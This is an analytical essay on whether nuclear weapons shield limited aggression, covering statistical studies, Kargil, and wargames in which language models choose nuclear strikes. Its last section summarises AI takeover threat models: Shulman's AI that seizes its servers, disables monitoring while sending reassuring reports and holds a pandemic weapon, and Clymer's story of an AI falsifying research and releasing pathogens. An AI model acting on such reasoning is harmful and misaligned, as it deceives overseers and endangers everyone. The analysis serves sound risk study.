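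His estimate for war was suspiciously large, implying that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than a pair without nuclear weapons. An estimate that large usually means that the model has almost no relevant data. If a group contains no wars, a standard regression fits the data better and better as the group's estimated chance of war falls towards zero, so the calculation never settles on a final estimate.

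The absence of war between nuclear pairs would prove little. If, to use an invented figure, ordinary pairs went to war once in every 5,000 records, the 1,115 records for nuclear pairs would contain about 0.2 wars on average. Finding none would be the most likely result even if nuclear weapons had no effect. Counting a single war, such as Kargil, would make the rate for nuclear pairs more than four times the ordinary rate.

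Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, retested Rauchhaus's claims with methods they considered more appropriate and adjusted for earlier conflicts between each pair of states. They found no significant support for either half of the paradox. Two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight a war, nor were they significantly more or less likely to have low-level disputes.

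This result seriously undermines the claim that the paradox is a general law, but it is weaker evidence that the effect never occurs. "Not significantly" means that the data do not allow a firm conclusion. With only 44 nuclear pairs, an effect confined to one or two rivalries could easily go undetected. Most of the pairs are peaceful, such as Britain and France, so the average across them reveals little about the conflict over Kashmir.

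Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, though not more war, between two states when only one had nuclear weapons. They think this is because a state's interests expand after it gets the bomb, so it becomes involved in more disputes, although a nuclear shield could also explain the finding. If the weapons worked as a shield, the extra disputes should appear especially where the nuclear state had the weaker conventional forces. Bell and Miller conclude that nuclear weapons do not appear to "provide a shield behind which states can aggress against more powerful conventional-armed states".

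This test covers only nuclear states facing conventionally stronger opponents without nuclear weapons. Such pairs are rare, since most nuclear powers also have strong conventional forces. Pakistan, the best-known case for a nuclear shield, falls outside the test because India, its stronger opponent, also has nuclear weapons.

When Russia invaded Ukraine, it needed a shield against NATO. Data on pairs of states would miss this, because the Russia–Ukraine record would show only a strong nuclear state attacking a weak non-nuclear one, and such an attacker seems to need no shield.

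The two explanations can also overlap. A government may pursue wider interests because its nuclear weapons make it feel safe from serious retaliation. Bell and Miller's finding therefore counts against the idea that weak states commonly use nuclear weapons as a shield for attacking stronger non-nuclear neighbours, but it does not rule out the protection that Pakistani officials described to Kapur.

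Two teams reached very different answers to the same question, which is a reason for caution about all these results. In a post for LSE (2013), Bell and Miller urged scholars of nuclear proliferation to make their work transparent and easy to replicate, because policymakers often lack the training to assess the statistics themselves.

### Comparing rivals with rivals

Later critics focused on how states were compared. In *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, Suh (2023) reanalysed Bell and Miller's evidence that nuclear-armed states start more conflicts than other states. He found that the result depended heavily on including every pair of states in the world and on pooling them in one regression, as if they differed only in the ways the researchers had measured. When he used methods that allow for other differences between pairs, the emboldening effect was much less robust. He reports a robust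 deterrent effect instead.

Suh's result weakens the only emboldening effect that remained in Bell and Miller's analysis. His approach has its own limitation, because methods that allow for lasting differences between pairs of states tend to rely most on pairs whose nuclear status changes, and only about ten states have ever acquired nuclear weapons.

Bailo and Goldsmith studied three rivalries separately instead of averaging over the world. India–Pakistan, China–India and North Korea–United States each had enough data from before both sides had the bomb. For each rivalry, they used synthetic control, which builds an artificial twin from a weighted mixture of other cases. Economists often use this technique to judge the effect of a policy on a single region.

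The researchers began with about twenty pairs of states that had similar histories of conflict. A computer then weighted the pairs so that their average followed the real rivalry as closely as possible before the second state acquired nuclear weapons. After that date, the weighted average estimates what would have happened without the bomb.

The artificial India–Pakistan pair is a weighted combination of other pairs: 56.5% Egypt–Israel, 32.4% Greece–Turkey, 10.6% Nicaragua–Costa Rica and a trace of Chile–Argentina. It followed the real pair reasonably well until 1990, the study's date for Pakistan's nuclear capability. The real pair then became much more violent, while the artificial one hardly changed. This is the best statistical evidence that something happened in South Asia around 1990 that did not happen in comparable rivalries.

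The comparison does not prove that nuclear weapons were responsible. The uprising in Kashmir came at almost the same time, and no part of the mixture had a comparable uprising. The mixture also includes some nuclear weapons, because Israel, which makes up half of the largest ingredient, had an undeclared arsenal for much of the period.

Another difficulty is that the scoring puts all conflicts with 1,000 or more deaths in the same top category, so Kargil scores as high as the far bloodier wars of 1965 and 1971. The scores are also five-year averages, so constant low-level conflict counts for more than a short war in a quiet decade. South Asia therefore appears more violent after 1990 than in 1971. The scores are useful for studying low-level conflict, but a higher score does not mean that more people died in battle.

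Conflict did not increase in the other two rivalries. Conflict between China and India stayed close to the level of its artificial twin after India acquired its capability, which Bailo and Goldsmith date to 1988. They had expected this because neither country cared enough about the border in those years to take serious risks over it. A visit to Beijing by India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, also largely resolved a border dispute that year. The data end in 2010, before the standoffs of 2017 and 2020.

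North Korea and the United States were a harder test for the paradox. As in South Asia, the weaker state cared more about the outcome, and Powell's model of brinkmanship predicts more fighting under those conditions. Yet there was less conflict after 2006 than in the artificial pair.

This last result has two large weaknesses. It rests on only four years of data, and the sinking of the *Cheonan* barely counts in it, because the 46 dead sailors were South Korean and the record covers only North Korea and the United States. A nuclear state that fears a superpower may well attack the superpower's ally instead, and a study of pairs of states can miss such attacks.

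Bailo and Goldsmith also plotted conflict in three older rivalries, without building artificial twins for them. American conflict with the Soviet Union and with China rose after the United States got the bomb in 1945, but did not clearly jump again when either rival got one. China and the Soviet Union had little conflict while only the Soviets were nuclear-armed, and much more after China's first test in 1964. This is weak support for the paradox, because the two were allies in the 1950s and fell out before the test.

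So the paradox fits one of the three rivalries the researchers tested. Scholars study that rivalry most, largely because it seems to fit. The researchers conclude that the evidence for a general effect is poor. On the narrower claim about Pakistan, their result is consistent with what Pakistani officials said but adds little to it.

### Stability, destructive power and proxies

All of these studies treat nuclear status as yes or no, although the theories do not. They count a North Korea that had tested one small device the same as a Soviet Union with thousands of warheads. Bryan Early and Victor Asal addressed this in *Nuclear Weapons, Existential Threats, and the Stability–Instability Paradox* (2018) by examining how far a nuclear arsenal threatens an opponent's existence. This suits the theory better, because a victim can more easily fight a war when it risks losing one city than when it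 risks losing all of them.

*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) focuses on the link between nuclear stability and conventional instability that gives the stability-instability paradox its name. Trager built a formal model in which a state's reason to strike first depends on whether its opponent could retaliate and on what each side expects the other to do. In the model, conventional war is much less likely when either side has a strong incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. He combined the model with a new dataset that measures how stable the balance was between nuclear-armed states.

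The result from Trager's model supports Snyder. Kapur blames instability for the violence in South Asia, and he and Trager could both be right even though they seem to disagree, because they define instability differently. Trager, like Kurita, defines it as a reason to strike first.

In the newest study, *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) argue that results have been mixed because the datasets overlook indirect conflict, in which states act against each other without fighting directly. They added an indicator for it and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in it.

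This fits South Asia's history, where Pakistan turned to militants after its own soldiers failed to hold ground. It also makes Bell and Miller's null result weaker evidence against the thesis, since pairs of nuclear states might have as many direct disputes as other pairs but do more harm through proxies.

However, the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposing sides in wars across several continents, and their global rivalry might have led them to do so even without nuclear weapons. A state that uses proxies to avoid direct combat also isn't necessarily using its arsenal as cover. It might fear its opponent's nuclear weapons without having any particular confidence in its own.

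### The record of demands

If nuclear weapons worked well for forcing other states to give in to demands, states would have less need to seize things first and rely on a nuclear shield afterwards. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested how well the weapons work for this purpose in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) and later in a book, *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*. They used a dataset of more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused.

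Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for challengers without them. After adjusting for other factors, the study found no reliable advantage for nuclear states, but it did not conclude that the bomb makes threats less effective. Like Schelling, it argues that a target has good reason to doubt a threat that would do the challenger so much harm if carried out.

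The raw percentages may understate the effect of nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers may make harder demands, or make them of more stubborn opponents. A target that fears nuclear weapons may also give way before anyone issues a formal threat, and the data would not include that success. Many of the threats from nuclear-armed states had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, so the comparison measures whether having the bomb makes a state's demands more likely to succeed in general. There is little sign that it does.

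Matthew Kroenig took a more favourable view of nuclear weapons in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, published the same year. He examined 52 pairings of opponents in crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get what it wanted. He argues that a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one.

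The two findings conflict less than the scholars' public debate suggested. Kroenig compares larger arsenals with smaller ones, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compare states with and without nuclear weapons. Kroenig also counts a state as the winner of a crisis if it achieved its aims, even purely defensive ones, so a government can win by stopping its opponent from changing anything, without extracting a concession.

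Kroenig's sample is also small. He counts each confrontation twice, once from each side, and some crises include several pairs of opposing states, so the 52 cases contain much less independent information than 52 separate crises would. The United States had the larger arsenal for much of the Cold War, but it also had the stronger economy and navy, which may explain some of its victories.

Neither study measures a nuclear shield directly. If Kroenig is right, a state with a small arsenal should get less protection against an opponent with a large one, so the shield would be less useful to North Korea against the United States than to Pakistan against India. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear weapons are useful for deterrence, which the shield depends on, so their results are not evidence against it.

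### Territory taken and territory ceded

States also seize land far more often than they obtain it by threats. If Altman's 112 seizures outnumber the cases of land ceded under threat by about nine to one, only about a dozen such cases occurred in almost a century.

This is a count of gains, so it does not mean that a seizure is nine times as likely to succeed as a demand. States may make few open demands for land, perhaps because they expect a refusal.

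Nuclear weapons cannot be the main reason for the difference, because most states have never had any. The Baltic port of Memel, now Klaipėda, changed hands by both methods before nuclear weapons existed. In January 1923 Lithuanian troops posing as local rebels took it from a small French garrison that was holding it for the Allies. The Allies complained and then accepted the result. In March 1939 Germany demanded it back, and Lithuania handed it over within days.

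Lithuania seized French-administered Memel in 1923, using much the same disguise that Pakistan would use at Kargil, and kept it for sixteen years. Lithuania was far weaker than France, but it succeeded because France did not care enough about Memel to fight for it. Germany's demand for the territory in 1939 succeeded because Germany had overwhelming force nearby and Lithuania had no ally willing to help. The outcomes depended on local strength and on how much the victim valued the land. Both would matter just as much if the attacker had nuclear weapons.

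States without nuclear weapons have made limited attacks on states that had them. On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai and the Golan Heights, territory that Israel had captured in 1967. Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, planned to hold a strip of land across the Suez Canal and force the great powers to restart diplomacy. On 2 April 1982 Argentina's military government seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, an acknowledged nuclear power, expecting it to accept the loss.

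In both wars the attackers correctly judged that their opponents would not use nuclear weapons to defend land outside their core territory. An attacker does not need nuclear weapons of its own to exploit the fact that a nuclear reply would be out of proportion to a small provocation.

The outcomes depended on conventional forces. Israel recovered from its early losses, bombed Damascus and crossed to the Egyptian side of the canal, and by the ceasefire its troops were about 100 kilometres from Cairo. But Egypt kept a foothold on the eastern bank, and it regained all of the Sinai through the 1979 peace treaty. Britain sent a naval task force 13,000 kilometres and retook the Falklands in ten weeks, in a war that killed about 900 people across both sides.

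Britain avoided bombing the Argentine mainland during the Falklands War, even though aircraft based there were sinking British ships. Argentina had no nuclear weapons to deter such an attack. Distance, a shortage of suitable aircraft and the need for foreign support were enough to keep the war around the islands. India similarly kept the fighting at Kargil on its own side of the Line of Control.

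## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to simulate nuclear crises with large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can read a scenario and write a reply. A simulated crisis can be run many times, whereas nobody can rerun the Kargil war without Pakistan's nuclear weapons to see what India would have done. The models play or advise the leaders of nuclear states, so the results are also relevant to how an AI might handle nuclear threats.

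### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne loosely based the two fictional states, Alpha and Beta, on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had more and better nuclear weapons, while Beta had a far larger army.

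On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Any nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of escalating further by accident, and only the side that took it knew the escalation was accidental. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

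In 95% of the games, at least one side chose a limited nuclear strike or a higher option on the list. Two of the higher options are only threats of an all-out attack, so the figure may overstate how often nuclear weapons were used. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 twice chose a lesser option that an accident turned into all-out war.

Nuclear threats usually failed to make an opponent back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, the mildest being an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of these actions, and after 18% of those at or above the level of a limited strike. An appendix gives a different count for that higher level, 4 out of 28, or 14%. Opponents de-escalated after 77 of 285 (27%) explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that".

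These numbers come closer to measuring compellence, or whether a threat makes an opponent back down, than deterrence, although Payne treats them as failures of deterrence. A deterrent threat works if the opponent does no more than it was already doing. In his count of explicit threats, Payne groups opponents that held steady with those that escalated. An opponent that limited itself to conventional fighting because it feared a nuclear reply would therefore count as a failure, even though a state relying on a nuclear shield wants exactly that result. The low percentages resemble the historical record of demands by nuclear-armed states, which succeeded about a fifth of the time, but they are weak evidence about whether an arsenal can limit an opponent's reply.

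No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or 6.9% of the time. Payne classes this as the status quo, but it would be a withdrawal for a state whose troops had advanced, so the finding depends partly on how he labelled the options.

### What deadlines did to GPT-5.2

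Nine of the games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the games with deadlines.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses against other models | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Median of its highest action in each game, on a scale up to 1,000 | 175 | 900 |
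| Share of games in which it chose a limited nuclear strike or higher | 17% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 usually promised restraint and kept its word when there was no deadline, and its opponents learned that they could push it. When there was a deadline, it held back until it was about to lose. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

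In another game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. It took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a recent nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear strike and won outright. A victim that expects to lose something permanently at a deadline may accept risks it had earlier refused. An attacker that hopes a ceasefire will let it keep its gains, as Pakistan's planners did at Kargil, gives the victim such a deadline.

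The deadlines may not account for the whole effect, because the games that had them also had more alarming scenarios. In one, the player was told that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. In another, the player's government faced destruction, and the instructions included the line "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. It is also not entirely clear which games had an enforced deadline, because he lists the mineral contest only among those that stopped at turn 15 but quotes moves from its turns 16 and 40.

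Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from its training, in which people reward answers they consider helpful and harmless. He accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. If the explanation is right, the training raised the threshold for nuclear use without ruling it out. Even under pressure, the model described its strikes as limited to military targets.

### Reasoning that resembles a nuclear shield

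Payne found that the models usually kept escalating instead of stopping to protect what they had gained. Two of the passages he quotes come closest to describing a nuclear shield.

On turn 13 of one game, Claude was ahead of GPT-5.2 and planned to "consolidate my territorial gains through sustained conventional pressure", while avoiding nuclear signals because they might lead to miscalculation. Nothing in the quoted passage suggests that Claude was relying on its nuclear arsenal to deter GPT-5.2.

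Gemini came closer to this in a game against a copy of itself. After an accident made it look more reckless than it was, it wrote, "I will leverage this 'madman' perception to solidify my territorial gains." Schelling's chemist, who carried explosives in his coat, relied on the same kind of reputation.

Payne doesn't count how often models reasoned like this, in either the main text or the appendices. The two passages show that a model can produce the idea, but not that models often do or that the idea works. A model's written reasoning may also fail to explain its choice. Payne had the models write their assessments before they acted, but in the games without deadlines GPT-5.2 often described the danger it was in and then did little about it.

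### How the rules shaped the games

The scoring put any side that tried to use a nuclear shield at a disadvantage. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A model that stopped escalating to hold the territory it had would lose ground to an opponent that kept escalating. In a real crisis, troops dug in on a ridge don't lose it just because the other side makes a more frightening threat.

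The rules also rewarded nuclear use. A threat to destroy cities had its full effect on territory only after one side had crossed the nuclear threshold in that game. A game ended as soon as one side had a large enough lead, so the loser had no turn to retaliate. This partly removed the fear of retaliation that normally makes nuclear threats hard to believe.

The assigned roles also affected the models' behavior. Payne told the models that Beta's leader was unpredictable and had a decision-making style that was "intuitive with bravado". When Gemini played that leader, its responses used the same phrase as a self-description and called its unpredictability a tool. Several scenarios included warnings that a player who backed down would lose its allies or face challenges elsewhere, so a model that never made concessions was partly following its briefing.

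Payne replies that each model played both sides and kept its own style on both, and that different models behaved very differently under the same instructions. This is a good argument that the roles don't explain the differences between models, but all three might still have been less aggressive in a game that let them hold territory safely.

All the players in the tournament were language models, and nuclear threats failed to make them back down. A human government might respond quite differently. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also cites a simulated US–China crisis in which Max Lamparth and colleagues found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts. If people are more cautious than models, nuclear threats may work better against people than they did in these games. The results for the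 models are also uncertain, because the tournament had only 21 games.

### Newer models and different questions

Newer versions replaced Payne's models within the year, as he had expected. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models between July and October 2026, including GPT-5.2, which Payne had also tested, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, each model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers asked every question five times, shuffling the options each time.

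These models almost never recommended nuclear use. The highest rate was 1.9%, for Gemini, and Claude never recommended it. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

The contrast with Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks, because he counted whole games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across both players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. The remaining difference is probably partly due to Payne's scoring and to opponents that kept escalating, since the benchmark has no winner and no opponent that responds.

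The researchers also put different states into otherwise identical situations. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers for North Korea recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 20% for Pakistan, 11% for India and 10% for the United States.

The gap between Pakistan and India fits the view that the weaker state relies more on nuclear threats, but the models may just be repeating what people have written about the two countries. The researchers read a sample of answers and found that models drew on each state's known policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A model's recommendation that Pakistan make a nuclear threat is therefore not independent evidence for the theory of the nuclear shield.

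The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points.

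Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to human experts, so they cannot say whether people would have been more cautious or more consistent than the models. They also asked everything in English, although the choice of language matters.

### The same question in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same decision in four languages. Each model advised a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest with a state that had no nuclear weapons. Touchent instructed the models to win and did not mention civilians or morality. A nuclear launch would guarantee victory with no possibility of retaliation. Touchent presented the task as a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

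The table gives the percentage of runs in which four of the models launched, first in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | Losing | Tied | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 → 90 | 93 → 17 | 40 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 → 43 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 53 → 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 |

The Claude models were much more cautious in Japanese, and the language also affected Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other five models, including GPT-5.2, showed no such effect and launched in most runs regardless of language.

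A follow-up test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggests that the language the model reasons in matters more than the language of the prompt. The test used an English prompt for the scenario where Sonnet's side was already winning. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Because the prompt stayed in English, a faulty translation cannot explain the difference. However, adding the instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, although it gave the model no new reason to launch.

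Touchent's explanation is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, and that models learn this emphasis from their training text. Sonnet's Japanese answers did use moral language more often. The explanation is plausible but hard to test without access to the training data.

The weaker state in this game could neither retaliate nor respond, so the study does not test deterrence. One answer in Japanese still comes close to describing a nuclear shield. Sonnet, leading by 55% to 10%, chose full-scale conventional war over a nuclear launch and wrote, in translation, that "Nuclear weapons served their purpose as a deterrent." The game's scripted history gives little support to this claim, because the opponent had been attacking at its highest level for three rounds, including the one in which Sonnet's side armed its weapons.

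All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 0.01% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, but launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs in every language and scenario. In Payne's games it was either the most restrained player or one of the most dangerous, depending on the scenario. Its behaviour depended so heavily on the rules, the stakes and the chance of retaliation that none of these results measures a general willingness to use nuclear weapons.

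Small changes can also make a model more cautious. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a wargame with Mistral-7B, a small open model. Adding a short instruction to consider ways of de-escalating before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its choice of words less random cut the score by 48%. Larger models may respond differently, but an organisation that used a language model as an adviser could unintentionally change the model's advice about war by editing a sentence or adjusting a setting.

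## Whether a hostile AI would protect gains or make demands

The language models in those simulations acted for governments that already had arsenals. A hostile AI, meaning one that pursues its own goals against the people who run it, would start without an army, territory or bombs. There is no public evidence that any AI has catastrophic leverage today. Predictions about how one would use such leverage rest on argument, imagined scenarios and some evidence from much weaker systems.

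### Shulman's pandemic weapon

In Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, described how an AI might come to rival the nuclear powers. In his account, the AI would first secretly take over its own servers. The tools that developers use to monitor and correct it are software, so it could then disable them and keep sending reassuring reports. But people could still destroy the servers, so the AI would need some physical means of stopping them.

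Shulman thinks a pandemic weapon would suit this purpose, because it depends more on scientific skill than on large amounts of equipment. An AI that could kill most of humanity would be "playing at the level of the superpowers in terms of mutually assured destruction", where each side can destroy the other. He asks whether a government would still bomb the data centres once the AI had shown it could kill most of the country's people.

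Shulman does not think the weapon alone would be enough to take over the world. It would "hold off a lot of countermeasures" while the AI built robots and factories that could keep it running without people. He speaks of governments accepting the AI's demands, but the main demand is that they leave it alone, which is deterrence by Schelling's definition. The robots and factories are the gains the weapon would protect, much as Pakistan's planners hoped their nuclear arsenal would protect the peaks above Kargil.

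Patel objected that a government should prefer losing most of its population to losing control for good, since the AI would be seeking a takeover. Shulman replied that leaders would compare certain death now with an uncertain future, in which they might catch up with the AI or it might keep a promise to treat people well. This reply is strong if an attack on the servers would certainly set off the pandemic, but weaker if the attack has a fair chance of stopping the AI first.

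The threat of mutual destruction might also deter an AI less than it deters a government. Training constantly creates and deletes copies of a model, so Shulman suspects that an AI would care little about losing any one copy. If some copies survived with enough equipment to rebuild industry, the AI could accept a war that destroyed everything else. He admits that this would be extremely difficult technically, because with current technology the equipment would have to be very large.

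In Shulman's central case, the AIs stay hidden. Large data centres are easy to find and destroy, so an AI would do better to let people go on building computers, robots and weapons for it. The takeover would come when a government's largely automated military did not carry out an order. An AI might reveal itself sooner if waiting carried risks such as discovery, competition from other AIs or replacement by a newer model.

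### Goldstein on bargaining

Most conflicts end without a war, because fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, University of Hong Kong philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a model from political science to ask whether this would hold between people and AIs of roughly human power.

An AI and humanity can divide a pot of resources or fight over it. Suppose war would destroy 20% of the pot and the AI has a 30% chance of winning. The AI can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the pot from a war, and humanity can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.24 and 0.44 of the pot is better for both than war.

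No deal can satisfy both sides if they disagree enough about who would win. If the AI thinks its chance is 60%, it expects 0.48 from a war. Humanity still expects 0.56, and the pot is too small to give both what they expect. Goldstein thinks such disagreements would be likely. Nobody has fought an AI before, and a score on a capability test does not translate into a chance of military victory. People who think of AI as a docile tool may assume they cannot lose. Both sides would also have reason to bluff.

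A deal is also worth little if one side will soon be strong enough to break it. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may increasingly improve themselves. Suppose the AI's chance of winning would rise from 30% to 90% within a few years. It could then demand at least 0.72 of the pot, leaving humanity no more than 0.28. Humanity could expect 0.56 by fighting now, so an early attack might look better even if the AI asked for nothing in the meantime. These odds are invented to extend Goldstein's example. He cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a preventive attack of this kind.

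Some obvious compromises would change the balance of power. Accepting an off switch would weaken an AI, and being allowed to improve itself even a little would strengthen it. Goldstein compares this to the dispute over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground gained a military advantage.

He also cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational opponents can often reach bargains during a gradual shift in power, while sudden shifts are more dangerous. An AI that wanted to avoid a confrontation would therefore have reason to gain power gradually, or to hide any sudden gain.

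### Clymer's takeover story

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a fictional story by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, gives the same type of weapon a very different role. Clymer calls the story his worst nightmare and says it is not a prediction. The AI, U3, belongs to an invented company called OpenEye.

| Stage | What U3 does | Threat it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Takes over OpenEye's computers and falsifies research that might expose it | None |
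| Spreading | Lets foreign spies steal a copy of it, and runs other copies on small hidden clusters | None |
| Arming | Develops pathogens through front companies whose staff think they are doing medical research | None |
| Weakening its enemies | Feeds false intelligence to the United States and China until they go to war | None |
| Attacking | Releases the pathogens without warning | None |
| Bargaining | Offers vaccines and resistant crops to governments that surrender | Compellence |
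| Fighting | Uses decoys and hidden bases to outlast the states that refuse | None |

U3 never uses its weapon to deter anyone. It expects surviving forces, such as nuclear submarines, to hit back, so it first gets the two strongest countries to use up most of their long-range missiles on each other. It also thinks it has little time, because rival AIs are growing stronger. By the time it makes its offer, 20% of the world's people are dead. Russia surrenders, while the United States and China ignore the offer and fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities.

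The story shows that an AI with a pandemic weapon might not need a shield, but it is not evidence of which course is more likely, because Clymer chose what U3 would do. He also admits that he had not studied biology in earnest since high school. The plot depends on U3 deceiving its developer, several intelligence services and its own laboratory workers for months without a serious mistake.

### Whether people would know about the weapon

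None of the three writers asks whether an AI would meet the conditions that a nuclear shield needs, so one has to infer the answer from the nuclear cases. The comparisons below are not the writers' own unless attributed to them.

A weapon can deter only people who know about it. India and Pakistan proved that they had nuclear weapons by testing them in 1998, and the tests showed other countries little about how to defend against them. An AI with a pathogen has no equally convenient way to prove what it has. Governments may think it is bluffing if it only describes the pathogen, but giving them proof may help them prepare a defence. Patel suggested that the AI could release something that turned everybody blue. That might convince people, but it would also alert every government to a powerful enemy.

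Revealing the weapon could therefore provoke the attack the AI wanted to prevent. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews an argument that great powers would use cyberattacks or even missiles against a rival's data centres to keep it from developing an AI far more capable than people. Governments willing to do that to stop a rival's project would have at least as much reason to attack an AI that had announced it could kill most of their citizens, though the weapon would also make them more afraid to try.

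The AI would need something like a second-strike capability. If it ran in a few known data centres, governments could hope to destroy it before it acted. Hidden copies like U3's would make that much harder. Even an AI with no hidden copies might be safe for a while, because nobody could be sure that none existed. But the same uncertainty could lead a government to attack because it wrongly believed it had found every copy.

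The threat would also be more believable if the AI were about to lose everything, because releasing the weapon could not leave it worse off. But if people shut down only one of its data centres, carrying out the threat would kill the workers who kept the others running and provoke an all-out attack. Roy made a similar point about North Korea's nuclear threats.

People could therefore use salami tactics of their own, closing data centres one at a time so that no single closure gives the AI a good reason to carry out its threat. India's strikes since 2016 have tested the same weakness in Pakistan's nuclear threats.

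### Holding computers and supplies

At Kargil, Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not protect positions that India was able to retake. A hostile AI would have the same problem with some of its gains. Copied software would be very hard to recover, since deleting one copy leaves the others. But a large data centre can't be moved and needs electricity, cooling and replacement parts, all of which people could cut off without fighting for the building.

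Until the AI has its own industry, it has to protect both its computers and the people who supply it. A weapon that kills most of humanity is a poor tool for this. Carrying out the threat would also stop the power stations and chip factories, which would be close to suicide when the AI most needed protection.

A hostile AI would also have to compel people to act, which is harder than deterring them. Governments can comply with a deterrent threat such as "Do not bomb the data centre" by doing nothing. "Keep the data centre running" is compellence, because it requires many people to go on working, and they can stall or make deliberate mistakes. India had the same difficulty in 2002, when it demanded that Pakistan stop militants from crossing the Line of Control.

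An AI might do better to trade for what it needs. Shulman imagined one offering advanced technology to governments that were behind in AI, in return for workers and for servers that the AI would control. Patel hoped no government would be foolish enough to accept. Shulman answered that each might fear another would accept first.

A host with nuclear weapons could also shield the AI, since bombing data centres on the host's territory would mean attacking a nuclear power. Shulman thinks an AI could quickly make its allies too dangerous to attack. In Clymer's story, however, the United States and China still attack Russia after it surrenders to U3. By then they are losing their populations anyway and have little left to protect.

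### No obvious place to stop

A nuclear shield works best when the victim has lost little and would risk a great deal by fighting back. Pakistan's aims in Kashmir were limited, because it wanted a disputed territory and could not conquer India. An AI seeking independence from human control might not have limited aims, or might be unable to convince anyone that it did.

In the salami-tactics model, this makes F, the later losses that resisting now would prevent, very large. One new data centre under the AI's control might do people very little harm, but if they think it will lead to losing everything, they have good reason to fight over it.

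Suppose people consider a pandemic and an AI takeover equally terrible, and an attack on the AI has a 30% chance of setting off the pandemic but otherwise ends the danger. They should attack if they think leaving the AI alone carries a 50% chance of takeover, but not if they think the chance is 20%. With these invented numbers, the size of the AI's latest gain hardly matters, except as a clue to what it will do next. An AI would therefore take small steps mainly to keep people from raising their estimate of the danger.

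The AI could also insist that it wanted nothing more. Goldstein's argument about shifting power explains why people might not believe it. Even an honest AI would struggle to prove that a stronger version of itself would keep its word.

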